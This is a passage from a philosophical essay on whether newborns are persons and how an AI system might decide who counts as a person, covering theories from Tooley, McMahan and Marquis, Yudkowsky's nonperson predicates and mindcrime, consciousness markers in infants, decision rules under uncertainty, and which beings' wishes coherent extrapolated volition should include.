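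Permitting infanticide may not be enough reason to reject a theory of personhood. *Infanticide* (McMahan, 2007) argues that the main challenge to the ordinary belief that infanticide is wrong comes from other ordinary beliefs. Many people think that some abortions are permissible after the fetus could survive outside the womb, although a premature baby of the same age has the same abilities. Many also think that people may kill animals for fairly minor reasons. Anyone who holds all of these beliefs has to revise at least one or find a difference that justifies treating the cases differently, whatever theory of personhood they prefer.

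### Acts worse than infanticide

Rodger and colleagues think that infanticide no longer works well as a refutation, because too many philosophers are now willing to accept it. They therefore look for conclusions that are harder to accept. If infants have no right to life, and the interests of persons can outweigh theirs, then on these theories it could be permissible to:

- kill healthy infants
- take infants' organs for transplants
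- perform invasive experiments on them
- sexually abuse them
- choose which infants to kill by their race or sex.

In most of these cases the adults would have to avoid causing pain, or produce benefits large enough to outweigh it. The philosophers being criticized do not defend the whole list, and none defends sexual abuse. Singer strongly opposes taking organs from infants. But McMahan concluded in a 2003 book that his own theory would allow doctors to sacrifice orphaned newborns and use their organs to save other children. He admitted to "significant misgivings" about this.

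A defender could reply, as Feinberg does about infanticide, that permitting such acts would have terrible effects on society. Rodger and colleagues answer that this makes the wrongness depend on circumstances. Abusing a baby would be monstrous even if nobody found out and no other child were in danger. They want an explanation that covers every case, which seems reasonable.

Räsänen replies to the point about sexual abuse that a parent who washes a baby does nothing wrong, but an adult who touches her in the same way for sexual pleasure does, and that the difference lies in the adult's moral character. This reply does not depend on circumstances, because the motive is present in every case of abuse. However, it explains why the adult is wicked better than why the baby is a victim. A similar reply about race is that someone who kills only black infants shows contempt for black adults, who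 are persons. It has the same weakness, because surely he also wrongs the infants.

Räsänen applies Feinberg's idea of a child's right to an open future to lasting injuries. Adults have some rights that children cannot yet exercise, such as the right to have children, and sterilising a baby would destroy that right before she could use it. This argument rules out many experiments on infants, but it does not protect an infant whom the experimenters intend to kill afterwards, because she would have no adult life for them to damage.

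The list is most damaging to theories that treat personhood as the only source of strong moral protection. A philosopher could instead hold that persons have a special right to life and that infants have other strong claims, but would then have to explain where those claims come from.

### Potential, and the loss of a future

The most direct explanation of why it is wrong to kill a newborn is that she will normally become self-aware. Tooley objects by imagining an injection that makes a kitten grow into a cat that can think and talk. The adult cat would have a right to life, he says, but it would not be seriously wrong to kill an ordinary newborn kitten instead of injecting it. He then argues that stopping such a process is no worse than refusing to start it, if the motive is the same and neither choice takes much effort. So killing an injected kitten before it becomes self-aware is not seriously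 wrong either. An infant has the same potential as the injected kitten, so Tooley concludes that potential cannot be what makes it wrong to kill her.

Tooley's argument depends mostly on the claim about stopping and starting. He supports it by comparing two cases. In one, Jones shoots Smith. In the other, Jones wants Smith dead, sees that a bomb is about to kill him and gladly says nothing. The two do seem about equally bad. But Tooley limits the claim to processes in which only the final outcome matters morally. Someone who thinks potential matters morally will say that the injected kitten already matters, so Tooley cannot apply the claim to it without assuming that they are wrong.

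Christopher Kaczor replies to the story by separating two kinds of potential. An infant has *active* potential because she develops by herself, while an ordinary kitten has only *passive* potential because somebody has to inject it first. Räsänen objects that infants do not develop by themselves either, since somebody has to feed and look after them. This is not a strong objection, because adults need food too, and milk does not turn a baby into a different kind of creature, as the injection does to a kitten. A more serious problem is that embryos also have active potential. If a clinic were on fire, most people would save one five-year-old before any number of frozen embryos. Kaczor rightly says that choosing whom to save is different from choosing whom to kill, but the example still suggests that most people do not think death is as bad for an embryo as it is for a child.

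Marquis avoids the question of personhood by rejecting premise 4. He argues that killing an adult is wrong because it takes away everything valuable in her future: the experiences, projects and enjoyments she would have had, including those she would have come to value only later. People dying of cancer usually think of death as bad for this reason. A newborn has a future like this too, so killing her is wrong for the same reason, whether or not she understands what she would lose.

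This is probably the simplest explanation of why infanticide is wrong, but it has consequences that many people will not accept. A fetus normally has the same kind of future, so Marquis concludes that nearly all abortions are seriously wrong. He leaves open whether some animals have futures enough like ours to make killing them seriously wrong. He offers a sufficient reason not to kill, not the only one, so his argument does not settle whether it is wrong to kill an infant with a fatal illness who has little future to lose.

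### Time-relative interests

If death is bad because of the future it takes away, the worst time to die is at the very beginning of life, when the most is left. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan finds it deeply implausible that the death of a fetus is a greater misfortune than the death of a child or a young adult. He proposes that the strength of someone's interest in a future good depends both on how large the good will be and on how closely she is connected now to herself as she will be then, through memories, lasting desires, beliefs and character traits, all in the same working brain. A newborn will remember nothing of her first week and will share almost none of her present mind with the woman she becomes.

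A simple model multiplies the two. In the table, the connection runs from 0 to 1, each good year counts as one unit, and all the numbers are invented.

| Who would die | Good years lost | Average connection to those years | Interest in living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 80 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Five-year-old | 75 | 0.50 | 37.5 |
| Twenty-year-old | 60 | 0.90 | 54 |
| Seventy-year-old | 15 | 0.90 | 13.5 |
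| Adult dog | 8 | 0.30 | 2.4 |

The newborn loses the most years, but the twenty-year-old loses the most after the discount. McMahan, in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*, defends this ranking against objections from Tim Campbell. However, small changes in the numbers can alter the newborn's place. If her connection were 0.02 instead of 0.05, her interest in living would fall to 1.6, below the dog's.

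McMahan thinks the wrongness of killing depends on respect for persons as well as on the victim's interests. A man who will die tomorrow has little to lose, but killing him today would fail to respect him as a person. As Rodger and colleagues describe the theory, every being above some mental threshold receives this respect equally, and infants fall below it. An infant has an interest in living, but other people's interests can outweigh it because the infant is below the threshold. *Time-Relative Interests and Abortion* (2007) argues that if the theory permits abortion, it also permits infanticide.

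Injuries raise another difficulty. Suppose a painless injury to a newborn will deprive her of 10 units of good as an adult. With a connection of 0.05, her present interest in avoiding the injury is only 0.5. McMahan's original answer, given for injuries before birth, was to also count the interests the victim will have later. At twenty, with a connection of 0.90, her interest in avoiding that loss would be about 9. Applying this answer to newborns seems to make the injury worse than death, which scored 4, because a baby who dies never develops the later interests. *Stacking time-relative interests* (2019) points out that it is also unclear how to combine interests from different times. Adding them up would not work, since one injury would count again at every moment of her life.

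McMahan now thinks that his original answer often fails. He imagines a woman who ignores medical advice during pregnancy and causes her child to have spina bifida. The child grows up to have a different husband, friends, work and values than she would otherwise have had. As an adult, she may reasonably be glad of her life, so the injury did not, on balance, frustrate the interests she actually developed. McMahan still believes that the mother acted wrongly, but he compares her act to bringing a less fortunate person into existence in place of someone else. He also says that dying very early is much like never having existed, which raises the question in population ethics of whether one baby could replace another.

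### Why birth?

In *The Moral Significance of Birth* (1989), Mary Anne Warren, whose five traits exclude newborns, rejects the assumptions that a being's moral rights can depend only on facts about that being, considered alone, and that a single property decides who has them. She argues that relationships count too, and that birth changes them. A fetus lives inside a woman's body, so nobody can protect it without affecting her. After birth, other people can hold the baby, feed her and take over her care.

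Singh, in *Fetuses, Newborns, and Parental Responsibility*, makes the relationship more specific, arguing that a newborn is the proper object of parental responsibility and a fetus is not. A newborn remains the proper object of that responsibility even if her parents abandon her, so they still owe her care. Like other relational theories, though, Singh's explains little about what strangers owe a baby, which matters for orphans because they may have no one else.

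Philosophers have proposed many other places for the line. Tooley rejects conception, human shape, the ability to move, *viability* (the ability to survive outside the womb) and birth. He says that if a fetus could learn a language in the womb, nobody would make it wait until birth for a right to life. L. W. Sumner prefers the start of sentience, probably in the second trimester, and calls birth "shallow and arbitrary" because a baby has nearly the same body and mind just before it as just after. Viability depends on medicine as well as on the fetus. Warren notes that doctors can now save babies who would once have died, and that artificial wombs might one day make even early fetuses viable.

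People who think birth is morally significant have to explain why it matters when a baby in an incubator after 25 weeks of pregnancy is far less developed than a fetus still in the womb at 38 weeks. Bobier and Omelianchuk, in *A Dilemma for Appeals to the Moral Significance of Birth*, argue that anyone who rules out infanticide because of birth must either condemn late abortions that have no medical reason or explain why they are permissible, although many people feel that they are not. Class notes from Pomona College describe two simpler answers, that neither late fetuses nor newborns have a right to life or that both do, and present the second as better.

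Artificial wombs would make even the date of birth uncertain. Romanis (2019), in *Artificial womb technology and the significance of birth*, argues that a human developing in one would be a "gestateling", distinct from both a fetus and a newborn. Nick Colgrove disputes the distinction.

A later line based on self-awareness is hard to place, because self-awareness grows gradually and the mirror results show how much its apparent date can depend on the test. Birth happens on a known day and is easy to observe. English common law treats live birth as the start of legal personhood, and Warren argues that moving that point earlier would threaten women's basic rights. These are good reasons for a legal boundary at birth, but they don't show that a baby's moral status changes on that day.

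### Infants and animals

Anyone who still wants to ground full moral status in a mental capacity can try choosing a simpler one. The *argument from marginal cases* shows what this costs. The name refers to humans who lack the abilities of a typical adult, and the argument runs as follows:

1. If a capacity gives infants full moral status, it gives the same status to any other being that has the capacity to the same degree.
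2. Any capacity that all infants have, many animals have to at least the same degree.
3. So if a capacity gives all infants full moral status, many animals have full moral status too.

Warren points out that if sentience, the capacity to feel, is enough for moral equality, then mice are our equals, and flies may be too if they can feel anything. Even growing vegetables kills insects, so nobody could treat all those deaths as homicides. Making moral status depend on how sentient a being is would avoid this problem, but it would probably rank infants below adults, and perhaps some infants below some animals.

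The argument leaves open which belief to change. Singer uses it to raise the status of animals. He asks people who would experiment on an animal whether they would do the same to an orphaned human with severe brain damage and similar abilities. He is testing their consistency, not recommending the experiment. Tooley is willing to exclude newborns from personhood, but he is disturbed that some adult animals may have a concept of themselves, in which case people have been "murdering innocent persons" for a very long time.

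A third response is to keep the demanding capacity and protect infants in some other way. Saunders, in *Fetuses are not adult humans*, argues that we can explain why non-disabled adults are equal to each other without finding a property they share with fetuses. A property shared by those adults would be enough, and this could be true even if infants lacked it. *Reply to Christopher Kaczor on Abortion* adds that someone can accept a broad psychological theory of personhood and still think that conscious humans usually have some priority over animals. But that priority has to come from something other than the infant's present abilities.

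### What an infant can claim without being a person

Even if none of these attempts succeeds, premise 5 concerns only the right to life. Tooley thinks that killing a newborn kitten is not seriously wrong but that torturing one for an hour is. In his theory, a being's rights depend on what it can want. A kitten has no idea of a self, so it cannot want its self to continue, but it can want a pain to stop. It therefore has a right not to be tortured, and so does a newborn baby. Giubilini and Minerva also accept that it is wrong to cause a non-person unnecessary pain.

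The time-relative interest account does not make an infant's pain trivial. McMahan asks us to imagine that someone will erase all our memories, beliefs and desires, leave us conscious throughout, and then immediately torture what remains. Fearing the torture would still be rational. Suffering that is about to happen can matter to a being with no psychological connection to its own future, so the discount that reduces a newborn's interest in being alive at forty hardly affects her interest in avoiding pain in the next minute.

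The same reasoning covers many of her wants. A newborn can want milk or warmth without any idea that she will exist tomorrow. On Singer's principle of equal consideration, her pain counts as much as an equal pain in an adult. A designer who denies that she is a person could still require an AI system to give that pain its full weight.

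## How could a machine tell whether something is a person?

A designer who settles on a theory of personhood still has to turn it into a test a machine can apply. With a newborn, it is at least clear which being to test. But *Nonperson Predicates* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes persons who might go unnoticed because an AI system could create them by accident inside its own calculations.

### Persons inside a model

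The more accurate a model becomes, the more its calculations tend to resemble the thing it predicts. Yudkowsky's introduction to *Mindcrime* gives the example of an aeroplane. A rough model needs only the plane's shape and engine power, but an engineer's model has to simulate the air flowing over the wings.

Suppose an AI system predicts what Fred will do by testing many models of him and keeping the most accurate ones. A good enough model might reproduce his thinking so closely that, when used to predict his answer to "Are you conscious?", it would produce a yes for much the same reasons Fred would. The model could be a person without being Fred, or even human. If such models were people, the system would kill someone whenever it discarded an inaccurate one, and a model of Fred in despair might suffer while it ran. Yudkowsky worries that a system could go through trillions of such models.

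The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *mindcrime* for harm of this kind, which an AI system does purely by computing. Arbital's *Mindcrime* lists other ways it could happen. A system might model alien civilisations, test possible future versions of itself, or unintentionally build a conscious component for a routine job such as allocating memory. Even following the instructions on a toaster oven is easier with some model of what their writer meant.

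All of this assumes that running the right program is enough to produce a mind. Some philosophers think a simulated mind would feel nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Another objection is that an efficient system would calculate with ranges of possibilities and never simulate one exact Fred. Yudkowsky replies that this would be convenient, but that nobody knows whether it keeps a model from being conscious. He is also not convinced that an AI system able to create conscious models would necessarily know enough to avoid creating them. The human mind may not be the simplest mind that can be sentient, so a fairly primitive system might create a sentient mind before it understood the danger.

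### A test that can answer "don't know"

Yudkowsky proposes a safeguard called a *nonperson predicate*, a test that takes a program as input and returns 0 for "definitely not a person" or 1 for "don't know".

| The program is | Test returns 0 | Test returns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Must never happen | Must always happen |
| Not a person | Useful | Harmless, but the AI system cannot safely run the program |

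The test is deliberately one-sided, so designers would need only enough of a theory of consciousness to recognise some clear cases where it is absent. Similarly, someone with a nut allergy needs only to find enough dishes that are certainly free of nuts, without identifying every dish that contains them.

A perfect two-sided test is impossible. An older entry on LessWrong, an online forum, traces this to the *halting problem*. For any calculation, we can write a program that runs it and simulates a person only if the calculation finishes. A test that could always tell whether a program would produce a person could therefore also tell whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case. A one-sided test can return 1 for the programs it can't classify.

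The entry suggests using many one-sided tests, from simplest to most complex, so that the quick ones clear most programs. Since a single 0 clears a program, every test has to be trustworthy. Ten tests that each wrongly cleared 1% of persons could together clear as many as 10%.

A test that never mistakes a person for a nonperson is easy to write. Yudkowsky's *Nonperson predicate* gives the example "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person". But nobody could build a working AI system out of rocks, so a useful test must also clear some programs as nonpersons. These include programs complex enough to model humans acceptably, or to model the system's own successors, which are the programs most likely to be persons.

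Arbital gives several reasons to expect this to be very hard. Designers would need to know something solid about what consciousness requires, and philosophers disagree about nearly all of it. Designers also could not approve whole categories of program, because even in a model of bodies moving under gravity, a vast enough arrangement of bodies could in principle work as a computer that runs a person. Finally, a capable system will search for the most accurate model it is still allowed to use. If the test blocks the obvious ways of modelling someone, the next best way is unusually likely to contain a person the test fails to recognise. An error that would be rare among randomly chosen programs could therefore be common among the programs the system picks. In 2008 Yudkowsky admitted that he had no useful test.

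In a discussion on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested to Yudkowsky that an AI system could learn what people would count as mindcrime. Yudkowsky answered that the system would need a deep understanding of human views about consciousness, and might have to simulate people to get it. Christiano thought a rough understanding would be enough to avoid the worst offences, and that the system could ask a human about doubtful cases or avoid them. He seems right about the obvious cases, since nobody needs a theory of consciousness to be wary of a complete simulation of someone's brain. Language models have since learned from written text to discuss these questions in detail, which also slightly supports his view. But his approach offers less protection against a person hidden in a program that doesn't resemble a person, because the system would not recognise it as a case to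 ask about.

### Could running the test create a person?

Butnaru, a reader of the Arbital entry, pointed out that if the test runs a program and asks it whether it is conscious, a person may already have existed by the time the test returns "don't know". Studying the program without running it might not be safe either, because a sufficiently complex analysis could itself contain a person.

Butnaru states the problem formally. Let Π be the set of programs that could create a person when run, and let S be the test, so that S(π) means program π is safe. Computing S(π) also means running a program, so we first need to know that this program is not in Π. We could test it by running S(S(π)), but we would have to check that program first too, and so on without end.

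The regress stops if designers can establish that the test is safe without using it, which they could do for a very simple test. Hardly anyone thinks that measuring a program's length could create a person, so a test that cleared only extremely short programs would be safe to run, though nearly useless. Butnaru's objection therefore does not show that a nonperson predicate is impossible, but a useful one has to be simple enough for humans to trust and subtle enough to clear complicated programs.

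Yudkowsky had faced a version of this problem in 2004, since coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) depends on predicting what people would want. Readers often asked what would happen if modeling people well required creating new ones. He replied that humans imagine each other all the time, at least roughly, without creating new people. A ban on sentient simulations might limit how well a system could predict one individual, but humanity as a whole might still be predictable, just as pollsters can forecast an election without knowing how each voter will decide. For example, the system might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposal.

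That would not help much in working out what a particular child would want. Yudkowsky also worried that the ban could bias the results, prevent the extrapolation from starting, or block it on certain moral questions. One of his examples was what counts as a sentient simulation, the question the system would most need to answer.

### Three conditions for AI personhood

The specification of a nonperson predicate leaves open what the test should look for. One commenter on LessWrong complains that Yudkowsky uses "sapient" and "sentient" interchangeably. A test for sentience would count at least all mammals as persons. A test for sapience, if that only means intelligence, would count any sufficiently capable AI system as a person, even if it simulated nobody.

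Ward proposes three conditions that an AI system must meet to be a person. A system can meet each condition to a greater or lesser extent.

The first is *agency*. A system is an agent to the extent that it is useful to describe it as having beliefs and goals. Ward considers this equivalent to defining an agent by how robustly it adapts across many environments to achieve coherent goals. A chess program pursues victory very well, but only at chess. A language model can deal with almost any subject, but irrelevant details in a prompt may change what it does. Ward notes that reinforcement learning seems to make models more consistently goal-directed, and that tools such as internet search let them pursue goals for longer.

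The second condition is *theory of mind*, the ability to have beliefs about what others believe, and the ability to use it in language. Researchers have given models psychological tests that require recognising a false belief, taking a hint, or noticing irony or a social blunder. Training models to follow instructions improved their scores, perhaps because it rewards them for considering the other speaker's point of view. Ward is cautious about the results, partly because models learn language from text rather than by living among other speakers. A model might give the same answer as a human for different reasons.

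*Self-awareness*, the third condition, has four parts:

- Knowing facts about oneself. Asked questions such as when their training data ends, models did better than chance but much worse than the human comparison.
- Knowing that a fact applies to oneself. The philosopher John Perry saw that somebody in a shop was leaving a trail of sugar, and only later realised that it was him. A model might likewise know that certain systems should send their users regular updates, and send none because it does not realise that it is one of them.
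- Introspection, or learning about oneself from the inside. Models could predict how they would behave in imagined situations, and which questions they would answer correctly.
- Self-reflection, which includes judging one's own goals and changing them.

Ward adds that a person may need a body and a stable identity. If a company runs a thousand identical copies of a model, it is unclear whether they would be a thousand persons or one.

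Ward's paper is about machines, but suppose we apply the same conditions to a newborn.

| Condition | Language models, on Ward's evidence | Newborn |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Partial | Slight: she cries when hungry and feeds when she can |
| Theory of mind | High scores on some tests, but sensitive to wording | No sign of it |
| Language | Yes, in some sense | No |
| Facts about herself or itself | Some | No |
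| Introspection | Some | Unknown |
| Self-reflection | Untested | No |

The newborn fails, and does worse than a language model from early 2025. But she has a kind of self-awareness that the list largely misses. *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness*, a study of full-term and premature newborns, cites earlier experiments in which babies could tell their own cry from another newborn's within a day of birth, and their mother's voice from a stranger's within about three days. *Self-Unity as Ground Zero of Learning and Development* describes this as an awareness of one's own body that is present from birth and becomes an explicit idea of oneself only by the second year.

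A list of necessary conditions works as a nonperson predicate even if nobody intends it to, because anything that fails one of them is definitely not a person. If the commonsense view of infants is right, a machine using Ward's list this way would wrongly classify every newborn as a nonperson, which is the one mistake a nonperson predicate must never make. Ward could reply that the conditions are only for AI systems. But they come from Locke, Dennett and Frankfurt, who were writing about persons in general, so Ward would need to explain why they apply to machines and not to babies. Perhaps a baby qualifies for some other reason, such as what she will grow into. But then an AI system might also qualify for some other reason, and failing the three conditions would not prove that it is not a person.

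Someone like Tooley, who denies that newborns are persons, can accept the list as it stands. Yudkowsky may be closer to this view than to common sense. In a comment under his 2008 essay, he jokes that few existing beings are ambiguous apart from chimpanzees, a few medical cases and babies aged exactly one year, two months and five days. He adds that a system built on CEV could use a different definition for the beings whose wishes it extrapolates. Its designers might point to those beings without using any test of personhood.

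### Looking for signs of experience

None of Ward's conditions requires a being to feel anything, so they cannot show whose pain matters. Nobody can observe another being's feelings directly, so researchers usually start with adults who can describe what they experience. They look for *markers*, which are behaviours or brain activity present when adults report an experience and missing when they do not, for example under anaesthesia. Researchers then look for the same markers in beings that cannot report anything.

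A single marker of sentience proves little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a marker appears in 90% of sentient beings and 30% of others. Someone who starts at even odds and finds the marker should be 75% confident that the being is sentient. Four such markers would raise this to almost 99% if they were independent. But if all four were effects of a single process that can also happen without any feeling, the last three would add nothing, and confidence should stay at 75%.

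Human infants are a good case for the method because they cannot speak. Doctors usually judge whether an adult is aware by checking whether she can follow commands and describe her state of mind, and a newborn can do neither. A newborn is plainly awake some of the time, but that does not settle whether she has subjective experiences.

Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in the cradle*, describe two camps. On a *late-onset* view, consciousness needs mental abilities that a child is unlikely to have before her first birthday at the earliest. On an *early-onset* view, it is probably present at or soon after birth, and may begin in the last three months of pregnancy. They review four kinds of evidence and side with the early-onset view:

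- Connections between brain networks. Activity in distant parts of the brain rises and falls together in patterns that change when adults lose consciousness.
- Attention, or whether the infant picks out some things and ignores others.
- Combining the senses, as when a baby connects a voice with a moving mouth.
- Responses to *global oddballs*, which are breaks in a longer pattern.

For the last of these, researchers might play a baby three identical tones and then a different one, repeating the sequence until she should expect the different tone. Then they play four identical tones. No tone in that group differs from the others, so a brain that responds to the break in the pattern must have tracked the pattern across several groups. In adults, this response usually depends on being aware of the pattern.

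Defenders of the late-onset view can say that these markers only work in adults, who also have the mental abilities that consciousness requires. In a baby, the same brain response might occur without any experience. Finding these markers in babies cannot refute this, because the disagreement is about what the markers indicate. Still, the more of the adult pattern researchers find in newborns, the more the late-onset view depends on its claim that consciousness requires the mental abilities newborns lack.

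Later work supports the same conclusion but doesn't settle the matter. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* reports that connections between the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, and the cortex form at around week 25 of pregnancy. Many researchers consider these connections a foundation for consciousness, though their presence doesn't show that a fetus experiences anything. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) surveyed people at two leading conferences on consciousness. Most favoured the view that newborns are conscious. Large majorities thought infants have sensations and emotions, while fewer thought they have conscious thoughts or a conscious sense of acting. The most popular view was that self-consciousness appears after six months.

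A survey of experts adds no new evidence about babies, since many respondents will have read the same studies, but it does suggest that a designer who assumed newborns feel nothing would be disagreeing with most specialists. Newborns' experience is probably not just a reduced version of adult experience. According to Trinity College Dublin's *New research sheds fresh light on mystery of infant consciousness*, which describes the 2023 review, infants are aware of fewer things at once and take longer to grasp them, but can process a greater variety, such as the sounds of languages that nobody around them speaks.

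This method is much harder to use on AI systems. A newborn has the same kind of brain as the adults who provided the markers, so the markers can be applied to her fairly directly. A language model has no thalamus, and someone would have to decide which of its parts, if any, do a similar job. Its statements are also hard to trust. A model might write that it is in pain because it is, or because its training data contained many sentences by people in pain, and the text would look the same in either case.

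### Personhood as something people assign

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to look for a property that makes something a person. It treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society assigns, both what the being owes others and what others owe it. A society can separate these obligations and assign only the ones it needs.

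Maritime courts can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for harm it caused, because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, after more than a century of campaigning by local Māori, who regard it as an ancestor. Nobody had to believe that the ship or the river was conscious. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms somebody, a court could seize its money without first deciding whether it has a mind.

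The pragmatic view describes part of a child's position well. A newborn has rights but no responsibilities, and nobody had to test her mental abilities to decide this. But Leibo and colleagues also think that recognition as a person depends on following a community's norms and is always the outcome of social negotiation. A newborn can't follow norms or negotiate, so her rights depend entirely on what other people find it useful to assign. If a society assigned infants no protection, a pragmatist could call the arrangement harmful or propose a better one, but could not say, as most people would want to, that the society had overlooked a fact about infants.

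It also matters who decides what is useful. People harmed by a ship benefit from its arrest, and they can ask a court for it. The simulated Fred, who exists for half a second inside a machine, cannot ask for anything. He also lacks what Leibo and colleagues call *addressability*, a stable name or location through which others can identify a being and deal with it. If he can suffer, the pragmatic view gives others little reason to notice. It works better for deciding whom to hold responsible than for finding out who can be hurt.

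### Acting on a 1% chance

A designer who thinks there is a fact to discover may never be sure of it, and the machine has to do something in the meantime. Suppose it is considering whether to delete 1,000 programs, each of which has a 1% chance of being a person. On average, ten of them will be. Here is how three possible rules would treat them:

| Rule | Weight of each program | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
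| Count only what is more likely than not to be a person | 0 | 0 |
| Count fully anything with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance | 1 | 1,000 |
| Weight each program by its chance of being a person | 0.01 | 10 |

If each of 1,000 programs has a 1% chance of being a person, the more-likely-than-not rule protects none of them. Judging each program separately in this way will be correct for about 99% of them. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is a person is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%, so a machine that follows the rule and deletes them all will almost certainly kill somebody.

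The one-in-a-thousand rule protects all 1,000 programs, but it treats about 990 ordinary ones as persons. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, make a similar assumption about moral patients, that an AI system deserves moral consideration if the evidence leaves a non-negligible chance that it has interests that matter in their own right. Consideration can mean much less than full protection, so they are not committed to counting every such system as a whole person. They also think that taking an undue moral risk can be wrong even when nobody gets hurt, as when a driver speeds past a school and happens to hit no one. But the one-in-a-thousand rule, like a threshold for mental ability, turns small differences into large differences in treatment. A program whose chance of being a person fell from 0.0011 to 0.0009 would go from full protection to none.

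Expected weighting, the last rule in the table, has no such jump, and its total matches the expected number of persons. Under this rule, the machine should spare a program whenever killing a person would be more than 100 times as bad as the burden of sparing the program. Saving a paused copy on a disk would easily pass this test, while running every program forever might not. But the rule gives each of the ten actual persons only a hundredth of the weight she is due. It can also let very large numbers of programs outweigh everything else. A trillion programs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being a person, would together weigh as much as a million people, even if the one-in-a-million figure was little better than a guess.

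The rules give the same results if the 1,000 programs are copies of each other, although the gamble is quite different. Either all of the copies are persons or none are, so deleting them has a 99% chance of harming nobody and a 1% chance of killing 1,000 persons.

A low threshold seems safest for a decision like this one, where a mistake is permanent and caution requires little sacrifice. A nonperson predicate sets the lowest threshold, since it clears a program only when there is no real chance that the program is a person. Weighting makes more sense when protecting a possible person means giving up something that a definite person needs.

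For newborns, the main doubt is about which theory of personhood is correct. If most specialists are right that newborns are conscious and can feel, they count as moral patients even under the more-likely-than-not rule. But if a designer is only 40% confident in the theories that make newborns persons, the more-likely-than-not rule gives a newborn no weight as a person, the one-in-a-thousand rule gives her full weight, and expected weighting gives her 0.4. If a persuasive article raised the designer's confidence to 60%, the weights would be 1, 1 and 0.6, even though the newborn hadn't changed.

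## Whose preferences should an AI system learn from?

A designer could give a newborn's pain its full weight, and even treat her as a person, without taking any of a system's aims from her. Whether the system should take some of its aims from her is a question of standing. The most detailed argument about standing concerns coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), because anyone building a system on CEV must name the beings whose wishes it starts from. Arbital's answer is every human now alive, including very young children, and its case rests largely on arguments against the alternatives.

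### Why living humans?

Arbital first considers adding all other mammals. One reason against this is that people may be wrong to think mammals matter, and including them could make the mistake permanent. Another is that the mammals' improved wishes might be horrible, for example if they outvoted humans and chose to rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals. A project's staff could use both reasons to exclude everyone but themselves, so the entry relies more on a third, which is that programmers have no particular reason to side with people who care about animals against people who don't. They can give everyone a share of influence, and those who want to protect animals can use some of their share to do so.

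The next candidates are all *sapient* beings, meaning any with something like human intelligence, anywhere in the universe. Many of them might have wishes as alien to us as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose larvae eat caterpillars alive. If including them is a good idea, an AI that follows the extrapolated wishes of humans can include them later. Nonhuman sapient beings are also not here to protest or withdraw their political support.

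The dead are harder to exclude, because their wishes would be far less strange and some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, helped to develop AI. Arbital still leaves them out for simplicity. "The people who are still alive" is a *Schelling point*, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out, and it covers everyone in current politics. The system can add the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, if a large majority of the living would want to include him, and he cannot object if it never does.

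The promise that humans can add others later applies equally well to any starting group, so it can't be a reason to choose one over another. It would even justify starting with one person, who could later decide to include everybody else. In these arguments, the real difference between living adults and the other groups is that living adults can object.

### Four reasons to include young children

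Very young children cannot vote for or against anything, yet Arbital includes them. It groups them with tribes that have never heard of AI and with people frozen after death whom future medicine might revive. It gives four reasons:

1. Much of the motivation for CEV is to avoid being a jerk, and ignoring powerless living people seems worse in this way than ignoring the powerless dead.
2. Children will live in the future that the system shapes.
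3. Their relatives might take offence if the system ignored them.
4. Including them keeps the boundary simple.

A cow is also alive and powerless. The first reason excludes her only because it is limited to people, and whether to consider only people is the question in dispute. The second reason also applies to animals. Most farm animals have short lives, but a young giant tortoise could outlive every adult who works on the system.

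The third reason does separate children from most animals. Many owners think of a dog as family, but far more people would oppose an AI project that ignored their daughter than one that ignored their dog. However, this reason makes a child's inclusion depend on how adults feel about her. An abandoned baby may have no relatives who would take offence, though she most needs someone to take her wishes into account.

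"All living mammals" is about as simple to state as "all living humans". People would probably agree more easily on the human boundary, but it is less simple than it looks. A designer has to decide whether a fetus counts the day before birth, and either answer would draw the project into the dispute over abortion. Because people are born and die every minute, the designer may also have to set a cutoff date. A baby born a minute after the cutoff would then have no standing, despite being almost no different from one born a minute before it.

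We can also apply Arbital's reasons for excluding animals to infants. Adults may be wrong to think that newborns matter as much as adults do. If newborns should have standing, adults' extrapolated wishes could grant it later. And newborns will not withdraw political support if excluded. This is a version of the argument from marginal cases, applied to standing instead of moral status.

Only the worry about horrible wishes clearly applies differently to infants and animals. With more knowledge and better reasoning, a human baby would presumably want things that other humans could recognise, but we can't presume this of a cow. This may be the best reason to include infants but not animals, though it is not on the list of four. It depends on a system being able to work out what a newborn would want, which is much harder than working out what her parents would want.

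### Bargaining and moral importance

These arguments mix two reasons for including someone. The *bargaining* reason is that the project needs their cooperation, because people it leaves out may obstruct it or race to build their own system. The *moral* reason is that they matter morally, even if they could never cause the project any trouble.

Habryka defends the bargaining argument in *Moral Alignment*, a 2025 forum discussion about whether AI should serve all sentient beings directly. Habryka argues that each of us would ideally like a powerful system to follow only our own values, which already include our concern for others. A shared base is therefore a deal among those who control what AI systems will care about. Humans have to coordinate with one another to get such a system built, but not with animals. Animals can still get a share of the future from the people who care about them.

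That explains why a project would include a rival government, but not why it would include a two-year-old. She cannot fund the project, sabotage it or start a competing one. If her parents love her, their own wishes already reflect that love, and Habryka makes the same point about animals. Democracies deny young children the vote with very little resistance, partly because the children have no political power to resist with.

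A defender of bargaining could say that simple rules are easier to agree on and to check, and that any exception leads people to demand more. Habryka makes this argument for "each alive human one vote", and points out that many countries already come close to one person, one vote. But none of those countries lets two-year-olds vote. If existing institutions show what people can readily agree on, the natural rule seems to be one *adult*, one vote.

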